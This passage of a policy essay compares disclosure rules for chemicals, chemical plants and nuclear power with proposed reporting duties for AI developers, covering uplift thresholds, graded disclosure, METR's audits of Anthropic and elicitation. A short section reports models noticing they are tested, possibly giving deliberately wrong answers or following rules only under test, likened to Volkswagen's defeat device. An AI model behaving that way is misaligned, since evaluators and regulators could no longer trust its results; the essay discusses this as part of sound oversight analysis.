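In *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting For PFOA* (2003), Robert Bilott used DuPont's own files to reconstruct what happened next. He represented residents who were suing the company, so he had reason to pick the most damaging documents. They show that within 11 days DuPont decided to remove all female workers from jobs where they might be exposed. In April, a company epidemiologist proposed a study of workers' pregnancies, noting that two malformations in ten exposed births would be significantly more than expected from the national rate of 2 in 1,000. At that rate, two or more malformations in ten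 births would happen by chance in only about one in 5,600 such groups.

In May, the company's laboratory found PFOA in one baby's umbilical cord blood, at 0.055 parts per million, compared with 0.070 in the mother's blood. DuPont's records also listed two exposed workers whose children reportedly had eye defects, though one case was unconfirmed. On July 22, a business manager announced that the pregnancy study was on hold.

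The suspicion about birth defects may have been wrong. In February 1982, scientists from 3M and DuPont agreed to interpret further animal studies as negative, and DuPont then decided that women could return to the jobs. But the cord blood showed that PFOA could pass from a mother to her fetus, whatever its effects on the fetus. The EPA had evidence of this transfer only from animals, and DuPont did not send the agency the human results.

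DuPont also found PFOA in local drinking water. By 1987 it understood that PFOA levels in the tap water of nearby homes exceeded the company's own guideline of 1 part per billion. When the EPA asked in 1997 for all known toxicological information about PFOA, DuPont left out the 1981 blood tests. The agency learned of them from Bilott on March 6, 2001.

In July 2004 the EPA (2004) announced a complaint against DuPont covering the blood tests, the water and the 1997 reply. In December the agency filed another over blood samples from twelve residents, whose PFOA levels ranged from about 3 to 25 times the national average. DuPont then sent the agency 41 boxes of documents, in which officials found three rat studies from 1997 that the company should also have reported.

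The case ended in December 2005, when DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on research and school chemistry projects, according to the EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*. The $10.25 million was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently and admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

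The penalty could in theory have been much larger. In a December 2005 memo, which the EPA (2013) later put online, officials counted 7,204 days between the blood results and Bilott's letter. The maximum penalty for that violation alone was $183.8 million, based on a daily rate of $25,000 that rose to $27,500 in 1997. But a judge might have decided that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work, and the agency's penalty policy would then have cut the figure to $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties could instead have reduced it to $16.6 million. DuPont was also ready to argue that the human results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted.

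Regulators became much stricter about PFOA after they finally received the results. In 2002, DuPont had to provide clean water only where the level exceeded 150 parts per billion. By 2017 the limit was 0.07 parts per billion, less than a two-thousandth of that. DuPont could not have known in 1981 how low the limit would go, which is a good reason to report a finding before anyone is sure what it means.

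### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

The EPA's Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996, requires chemical plants to describe accidents that haven't happened. A plant that holds more than a set quantity of any of about 140 toxic or flammable substances must file a plan and update it at least every five years. The plan includes a worst-case scenario, at least one alternative scenario and an accident history.

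The company can't choose convenient assumptions for the worst case. For a toxic gas, section 68.25 of the EPA's regulations and related sections require it to assume that:

- the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe escapes over 10 minutes, at ground level
- the wind is light, at 1.5 metres per second, and the air is so stable that the gas disperses slowly
- alarms, sprinklers and staff do nothing to help, though the company may count a wall or other passive barrier that would survive the accident

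The company then works out how far the gas could travel before its concentration falls to a fixed level, and estimates how many people live within that distance. It does not have to say how likely the accident is.

For example, a water treatment works might keep chlorine in cylinders that each hold 2,000 pounds. If one cylinder empties in 10 minutes, it releases 200 pounds a minute. The fixed level for chlorine is about 3 parts per million, which most people could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting harm. According to the EPA's tables, the gas would stay above that level for about 3 miles in open country and 1.3 miles in a built-up area. A circle with a radius of 3 miles covers about 28 square miles, so at 500 people per square mile the plan would report about 14,000 people. A real release would reach far fewer of them, because the wind would carry the gas in only one direction.

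The alternative scenario describes a more likely accident, in typical weather, and may take into account alarms and other active safeguards. At the same plant, it might be a leaking valve that releases 15 pounds of chlorine a minute, which would be dangerous for a few hundred yards. The accident history lists releases from the previous five years that caused deaths, injuries or significant damage, or made neighbours evacuate or shelter indoors. It also gives their causes and the changes made afterwards.

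Congress has limited public access to the worst-case data because the data could also help an attacker. In 2024 the EPA issued a rule meant to give people living within six miles of a plant more information about its hazards. The rule also required some plants to consider safer technology, and required outside audits after certain accidents. It did not change the worst-case assumptions. The agency said in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed removing or narrowing much of it.

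### A trigger for one biology result

An AI rule could combine section 8(e)'s general wording with numbers like the EPA's. For biological weapons, it might read:

> A developer must notify the agency within 7 days of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its models, without safeguards, substantially helps people with no laboratory training complete a step in making a pathogen capable of mass harm. The developer must send its full results within 30 days of obtaining that information.

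Guidance could then specify which uplift results are reportable. The cut-offs below are only examples, and biologists would have to set the real ones for each task.

| Rise in novices' success rate without safeguards | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points or more | Yes, even if it has not released the model |
| 3 to 10 points | Yes, if outsiders can use the model or download its weights |
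| Less than 3 points | No, unless other evidence points to a substantial risk |

The 15-point result from the earlier example would reach the agency within a week, even if the developer got it six months after release. The developer could not withhold the result on the grounds that the test used a harmless procedure instead of a real pathogen, but it could make that argument in the report, as a chemical company can when it doubts that a rat study applies to people.

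Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that helps novices with one step may be useless for the next. They recommend measuring the increase in risk against a suitable baseline, here the group with only internet access, and leaving a margin of safety. That is a reason to set cut-offs below the level at which experts would be sure of a danger.

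The trigger should not require statistical significance, because developers could then avoid it by running small studies. With 20 people in each group, a rise from two successes to five is 15 percentage points, but it could easily be due to chance. Without that requirement, there would be some false alarms. If the model gave no help and each person in both groups had a 10% chance of success, a study that small would still show a rise of 10 points or more about 21% of the time. The developer could note in its report that the result may be due to chance and repeat the test with more people.

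Section 8(e) has two gaps that an AI rule should not copy. Outside laboratories have no duty to report what they find, because their client has that duty. An AI rule could cover outside evaluators directly. Section 8(e) also doesn't require companies to look for dangers, although they are not allowed to deliberately avoid learning about them. A developer that never ran an uplift study would have nothing to report, so a reporting rule for AI needs a separate duty to test.

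### A consequence statement without a probability

A developer could also describe the worst case for a model without estimating how likely it is. The rule would set the assumptions, as the EPA does for chlorine. The developer could not count refusals or monitoring, because they resemble alarms and sprinklers, which the EPA excludes. It could count the removal of dangerous material from the training data, which is closer to the walls that the EPA allows, but only if testers had tried and failed to restore the knowledge. The rule would assume the same attackers for every model, perhaps five people with a year and $100,000.

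For the model in the example, the statement might read:

> If all safeguards failed, this model would raise the share of novices who complete the tested step from 10% to 25%. A group that completed every step could kill more than 50 people. We have not tested the other steps. We do not estimate here how likely such an attack is.

The figure of 50 deaths comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law. A more exact number would be mostly guesswork, because nobody has a table for pathogens comparable to the EPA's table for chlorine. Many capable models might therefore have almost identical statements, so readers would learn little from comparing them.

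The method fits AI agents better. The largest quantity in one vessel becomes the largest number of outside systems a model can reach at once, and the 10 minutes become the time the developer needs to shut it down. A developer might report that its agents can change files at 30,000 companies and that stopping them all would take two hours, and officials could check both numbers.

An alternative scenario could describe a jailbreak that spreads online for three days before the developer blocks it. The accident history would need to include near misses, which the chemical version leaves out.

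### Too many reports, or too few

Critics of a substantial-risk rule worry that its wording is too vague, so cautious companies will report everything and others nothing. EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015) says companies have both over-reported and under-reported because they misunderstand what counts as a substantial risk and what the EPA already knows.

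Even so, the volume has been manageable. The EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* counts 25,222 initial notices between 1977 and mid-December 2025, including those from an amnesty in the 1990s. In 2022–2024 the agency received an average of 552 a year, from about 35 companies. Staff spend about seven hours on the initial handling of each notice, so the intake needs roughly two full-time employees. This takes little staff time partly because the EPA only screens the notices to decide which chemicals deserve a closer look, and a notice does not necessarily lead to action. A company spends about 50 hours, or $5,000, per notice.

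There are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical companies, but the developers can test every new version of a model automatically. Without cut-offs, one developer could produce more alarming results in a month than the EPA gets in a year. The rule could exempt results that repeat what the developer has already reported about the same model. That exemption would have to be narrow, since DuPont planned to use a similar argument about its blood tests. For example, a developer that had reported a high score on a multiple-choice exam should still have to report an uplift study showing that the model helped real people.

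Vague wording makes a rule harder to enforce. In 1991, the EPA suspended part of its guidance on how companies should report contamination, and it did not finish replacing that part until 2003. When it asked for comments on the subject in 1993, many of the 49 companies and industry groups that replied wanted clearer criteria. When the EPA accused DuPont of failing to report the contaminated water, the judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the amnesty's terms, and officials feared they would recover nothing on that charge.

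They were more confident about the blood tests, and their case against DuPont seems to have made other companies more careful. By the end of 2005, EPA officials had seen a significant increase in substantial-risk reports since the first complaint. But companies still want clearer instructions. 3M recently told the agency that parts of its guidance were confusing or out of date. The EPA agreed and planned to publish a new draft for comment in 2026, more than 20 years after the last full version. Cut-offs for AI would need revising far more often, because the tests go out of date as models improve.

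## The case for telling authorities everything and the public a summary

When a chemical company reports a substantial risk to the EPA, anyone can usually look the report up. Publishing AI test results in the same way would be riskier, because a full account of a test of whether models can help make biological weapons might show an attacker which model to use and how. Engineers may also describe their mistakes less frankly if customers, competitors and lawyers will read about them. Supporters of graded disclosure therefore want developers to tell regulators, auditors and sometimes each other everything, and give the public a summary.

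American nuclear operators have worked partly this way since 1979. The public can read their event notifications but not the evaluations that their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), writes about each plant.

### The industry's own inspectors

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO that December, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.

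INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks to watch the staff at work and inspect the equipment. Some team members are on loan from other utilities. In the early 1990s, INPO visited each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. INPO's standards are broader than the NRC's and exceed the legal minimum.

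The team's report and INPO's rating of the plant, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), are both confidential. INPO can't fine a utility or close a reactor, but chief executives hear each other's ratings at a closed meeting, where a bad one is embarrassing. Ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' shared insurer. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility can't easily leave INPO after a bad evaluation.

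This pressure doesn't always work by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then condemned the company's management in a letter to its directors, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO had much more influence once a regulator with legal powers had acted.

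### What the NRC may read

The NRC's inspectors at every plant must read INPO's evaluation and check that the utility has told the NRC about any significant safety problem in it. But they may not take the report away or base regulatory action on it. Plant staff can therefore talk to INPO's team fairly freely, but the utility can't use INPO to hide a serious problem from the government.

Congressmen worried that the NRC was leaving its work to INPO. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections, though in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar.

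GAO did find that the public was losing information. INPO also studies accidents and faults and warns other plants about them, as the NRC does in its public information notices. In February 1990, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent operators a confidential warning about them. The staff dropped the notice. Over two years they dropped about 12 notices this way and issued about 180, so roughly one warning in 16 never reached the public. People could still read the reports on many of the individual events, but they weren't told that the NRC thought other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the plants.

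### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO's founding. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over the same two decades, reactors' output rose from 56% of the maximum possible to 88%. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill was impressed enough to recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, but only as a supplement to government regulation.

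It's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and ordered expensive changes to equipment and training. Operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, many reactors passed to companies that owned several and made money only when the reactors were running, which gave the owners another reason to avoid shutdowns.

Every American operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare member plants with non-members. They could instead test whether plants that got bad ratings improved faster than similar plants that didn't. That would be some of the best evidence on whether graded disclosure works, but the ratings are secret under that same system.

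Serious failures have happened under this kind of review. INPO had been evaluating Davis-Besse for two decades when workers found the hole in its reactor lid. Tokyo Electric belonged to INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, when its Fukushima plant melted down in 2011.

### Keeping the government's copy secret

Companies that give sensitive information to a US agency need to know whether the agency can keep it secret. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. INPO's reports led to one of the main cases on what "confidential" means.

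In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given the agency voluntarily. The NRC refused. To withhold them under a 1974 ruling, National Parks, it had to show that publication would either make such information harder for the government to get or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The courts argued for years over whether it had, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

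In August 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the old test for withholding information that companies have to provide, but created an easier one for information they volunteer. An agency can withhold volunteered information if the supplier would not normally release it to the public. The court reasoned that companies could stop volunteering information if the government published it, which they can't do with information the law requires.

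INPO's reports stayed secret even though the NRC had the power to demand such information. An agency could therefore accept volunteered documents instead of demanding them, knowing that this would keep them from the public. Four of the court's judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

The Supreme Court went further in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because their release would not do the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three and rejected the harm test. It held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court did not decide whether the promise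 is necessary.

The ruling made the difference between voluntary and compulsory reports much less important. If a future federal law made AI developers submit their test results, the agency could probably withhold them even if publication would not hurt the developers' business. Congress had made withholding slightly harder in 2016 by requiring agencies to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In a 2022 case about one of Sarepta's older drugs, the Second Circuit took such harm to mean harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

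An agency that wants to publish test results should say so before it collects them, because a developer would then find it hard to argue that it had been promised secrecy. Congress could also settle the matter by listing what the agency must publish.

### Three tiers for biology tests

The most detailed plan for grading AI test results comes from the developers' own industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biology test by who should see them. For the uplift study described earlier, the tiers would look roughly like this:

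| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The type of study, the participants' training, an outline of the method, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | The full attack scenario that the test was based on, the detailed method and the analysis |
| The developer, plus a few others who need it, such as security agencies | Any specific way to exploit the model, the training data and private test questions |

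The public summary would normally include the risk level before and after safeguards, and how well the participants did. The forum suggests that developers could disclose a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Experts consulted by the forum disagreed about how much to disclose about model enhancements, the extra training or tools that testers use to bring out a model's full capabilities. Many wanted to publish the details because readers can't judge a reassuring result without knowing how hard the testers tried. The forum put the details in the middle tier because there was no consensus.

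How much the public learns can also depend on the result. Some experts told the forum that a developer claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should publish more, so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. Withholding the details makes sense to avoid helping attackers, but the public would then learn least about the most dangerous models. An attacker could also infer from a sudden drop in detail that a model was worth trying.

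The tiers define who may see information but don't require anyone to send it. A developer could follow them and still never show a government agency its full results. The authorities would know everything only if a law required developers to report it.

### Reports to governments and rivals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for governments. Developers would tell them about current and planned training runs, including the computing power and data used, and would share test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards. Other developers and independent experts would get the information about risks and safeguards but not the commercially sensitive details of how a model was made. The paper, some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that the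 two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a technique for making a model safer can also make it more useful.

Only developers that contribute reports would receive them, so a company couldn't learn about its rivals' failures while hiding its own. But the company with the most advanced model may have the least to learn from the others, and so the least reason to take part, even though they need its reports most. INPO has less of this problem because a utility that left would lose its insurance.

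Kolt and colleagues also say the agencies need to keep secrets safe, understand what they read, have the power to respond and be independent enough to use it. An agency with weak security would be dangerous because it would hold every developer's worst results in one place.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that private auditors check a developer's safety claims using its confidential records, its models and interviews with its staff. The board and executives would get the full report. Regulators would get it in some cases, and outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version.

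The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. The highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Because models change constantly, an auditor's conclusion would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true. An oversight body would check the auditors, as one already does for the accountants who audit listed companies.

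Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants some of this in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation, along with evaluators embedded in the labs. In September he had called on developers to give such evaluators roughly the access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for graded disclosure. The company says it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see that information and publish their conclusions. The main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.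 Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

An early case shows what the public gains and loses from a summary. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that a figure above two was plausible. METR read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the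 catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

The public knows about this disagreement only because of METR, but can't judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, not that it would help attackers.

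METR had weaker terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The agreement let Anthropic block the whole review, but the company removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, while the later team also saw a great deal of other confidential data. Deeper access gives evaluators a better basis for their conclusions, but also more information that they can't publish.

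The White House has secured a looser promise from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord they signed on September 29, 2026 calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's own board. If the findings go no further, the authorities would not receive them in full and the public would not receive a summary. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31, but no date has been set for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

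### Who can trust a secret audit?

Critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can hold it to account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send its evaluators away. Amodei's proposed legislation could fix that particular weakness if it gave evaluators a legal right to stay.

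METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies affected the design of the exercise, which let them leave silently. If the company with the worst results leaves and nobody may say so, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, which would apply even if the evaluators were completely independent. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor's verdict is largely a personal judgement. Researchers can't develop better standards if they never see the evidence behind these verdicts.

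Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to learn from each other. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss its unreleased models by codename. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules. But this secrecy often stops AI evaluators from carrying lessons from one developer to the next, the way INPO's evaluators can between nuclear plants.

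### Confidentiality and candour

Secrecy can also protect a company from people with good reasons to want the truth. A customer choosing between two models can't tell which one did worse in its audit. Investors in Philadelphia Electric could not read INPO's criticisms of Peach Bottom before the shutdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself when its companies have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for more oversight.

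Supporters reply that nobody would have written the criticisms down if investors could read them. Suppose a developer's engineers would report 100 near misses a year in confidence, but only 40 if the reports were public. If public pressure got half of the published problems fixed, that would be 20 fixes. A confidential system would do better only if the regulator could get more than 20 of the 100 fixed without public pressure. The argument for secrecy therefore depends on a regulator that acts on the reports, and the White House accord does not provide one.

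The concern that publicity will make people less candid also applies more to some kinds of information than to others. Nuclear plants have publicly reported their shutdowns for decades because the law requires it. INPO mainly keeps opinions secret, such as whether a plant's managers are complacent, and no law can force people to be frank about that. An AI rule could likewise require developers to publish incidents and the main results of their tests, except for details that would help an attacker, while keeping auditors' interviews with staff confidential.

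Even confidential opinions may reach a courtroom. An exemption from public-records requests does not normally stop shareholders from demanding documents once they have sued, and a full audit report given to the directors would be good evidence of what they knew. Moran's bill would bar incident reports from being used in court, but an ordinary audit would have no such protection. Companies might therefore press their auditors to write cautiously, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the reports private.

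Companies could also keep information secret for only a set period, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for model weaknesses. Evidence of how fast Anthropic's research was going in October 2026 might be valuable to a competitor now, but will probably be of little use in two years. Anthropic could then publish most of what it redacted from METR's assessment, and outsiders could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

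## The case that these industries are the wrong models

Sceptics think the disclosure rules of older industries would work badly for AI, mainly because nobody can estimate how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, however many tests it has taken. Engineers can make this kind of estimate for a nuclear reactor, such as how likely it is to suffer core damage in the next year. A law can make an AI developer report a test score, but investors, officials and the public can't judge from the score alone how much danger there is.

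*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and collects the objections to doing so. The objections are that AI is software, which inspectors can't track the way they track uranium; that it develops faster than institutions can respond; that private companies lead its development; and that governments don't agree about its dangers the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Many of these objections are aimed at treaties and agencies for controlling nuclear weapons, so they count for less against the disclosure rules for nuclear power companies, drug firms and chemical producers, most of which are private themselves. Hatz found that works on domestic safety rules were quite optimistic about adapting practices from nuclear power and similar industries.

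### How engineers calculate a reactor's risk

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list initiating events, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each one happens, as the NRC explains. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system according to whether that system works. Some paths end with the reactor safely cooled, others with a damaged core. Another diagram, the fault tree, traces each system's failure back to causes such as a pump that won't start or a valve that someone left closed.

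The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* works through an example with made-up figures. A reactor loses its normal supply of water, and five other systems could replace it. The core is damaged only if all five fail. Their chances of failure are 95%, 26%, 12%, 32% and 28%, and multiplying these gives about a 0.27% chance that all five fail. That figure is then multiplied by how often the normal supply fails. If it failed once in 50 years, this path would lead to core damage about once in 19,000 years. Adding up all the paths that end in core damage gives the reactor's core-damage frequency.

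Suppose that frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and a country has 94 reactors, about as many as the United States. The chance of core damage somewhere in the country is about 94 in 100,000, or 0.09%, a year. In 40 years the reactors would run for 3,760 reactor-years between them, so the chance of at least one case would be:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 3.7%

A reactor core can melt without releasing much radioactivity, as happened at Three Mile Island. Engineers therefore also estimate how much would escape and how many people it would harm.

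A regulator can compare a reactor's estimated risk of core damage with a limit, and an investor can use it to calculate an expected loss. If core damage would cost the owner $20 billion, an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 is an expected loss of $200,000 a year.

### What a capability score leaves out

In the uplift study described earlier, the model raised novices' success rate at one laboratory step from 10% to 25%. Like the failure rate of one pump in a plant, this result covers only one part of the overall risk. The study doesn't show how many people want to make a pathogen, whether they could complete the other steps, or whether the model's safeguards would stop them.

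Researchers who assess these risks treat capability as only one part of the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI to assess separately what a model can do, who might misuse it, and under what conditions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates AI tools for biology by how capable they are, how easily people can get them, and how bad the consequences could be, and it treats the rating as dependent on context. A model available only to 200 vetted laboratories could get the same test score as one that anybody can download, but the downloadable model would be much more dangerous.

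*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to fill in the missing parts with a formula:

Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm if it does. To estimate P, analysts divide an attack into stages, from getting the materials to releasing the weapon, and multiply the chances of completing each stage. The method resembles an engineer's event tree, but most of the numbers are missing.

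Suppose a group that completes the tested step has a 1 in 100 chance of completing all the others. The model raises its overall chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. If the chance of completing the others is only 1 in 100,000, the model raises the overall chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 400,000. The uplift study would give the same result in both cases. It shows that the model made success 2.5 times as likely, but not whether success was a serious possibility without the model.

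Even that multiple is uncertain. A team skilled enough to finish one stage is more likely to finish the next, so analysts have to estimate the chances separately for each type of attacker. Attackers may also have several ways of getting materials or delivering a weapon, and a calculation that covers only one underestimates their chance of success. The formula is still useful for tracking trends. If automated laboratories made the physical stages easier year after year, officials could see the risk rising without knowing its exact size.

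### Guesses in place of records

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the missing numbers are hard to supply. A forecaster can base a probability on records of similar events, as car insurers do, or on a reliable theory of how the event comes about. Astronomers use both to estimate the risk from asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar events and no reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, so every estimate of its probability is a guess.

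Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A good track record would not show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with an otherwise identical one who never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the perfect forecaster could be expected to score better.

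The essay is about extinction, and smaller catastrophes have more precedent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993 and failed, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. But a few cases from before modern AI are a poor substitute for decades of records on pumps and valves.

Developers have sometimes avoided the problem by leaving out probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for how it stated the risk it would accept. The company set its threshold for biological weapons at "expert-level guidance" that made such weapons easier to develop or more severe, but it did not estimate how likely an attack would become.

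But most of the disclosure rules in the older industries don't need a probability. A nuclear operator reports a reactor shutdown without calculating how it affected the core-damage frequency, and a chemical plant leaves likelihood out of its worst-case scenario. The exception is the investor's test, which depends partly on probability, so the sceptics' argument weakens the case for relying on securities law more than the case for fixed triggers or substantial-risk reports. It also means an official who receives an AI report will have to decide what to do without knowing how large the risk is.

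### How hard the testers tried

A model's score on a capability test depends on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out its full abilities. They can write better instructions, give the model tools such as a search engine, train it further on similar problems or allow it more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts. If testers give it ten independent attempts and count the best one, it succeeds about 89% of the time. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore report scores of 20% and 89%.

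A safety team may have a few days to test a model before release, while a real attacker may have months to find the best method. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that safeguards interfered with the test. Readers can't tell which unless the developer describes the test in detail.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers that it thought they were testing it. This may not matter much in a biology exam, unless the model deliberately gives wrong answers, but in a test of behaviour the model might follow the rules only when it sees signs of a test.

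*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions Volkswagen as a warning to AI developers. The company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until the tests ended. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation with drug trials and civil aviation, and notes that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. A cancer trial can count survivors, but a test of whether a model helps people make weapons has to use a harmless substitute for the real task, and experts can disagree about how well the substitute represents it.

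Dave and colleagues also worry about companies competing on test scores, so they simulated an AI market in which developers invest in whatever the tests seem to reward. Keeping the tests private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but widened the gap on the other three. This suggests that keeping a test private won't always make it more accurate, though the simulation didn't cover dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score.

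### A standard for reporting, not for safety

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to give readers the details they need to judge a test. Its first version covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

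| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Who might misuse the model and how, and which scores would show that it has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions and how the testers marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to bring out its abilities |
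| Performance | The average or best score, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Comparison | How well people did on the same test, or another basis for comparison |
| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to study the results and any notable disagreements |

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing for missing it. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

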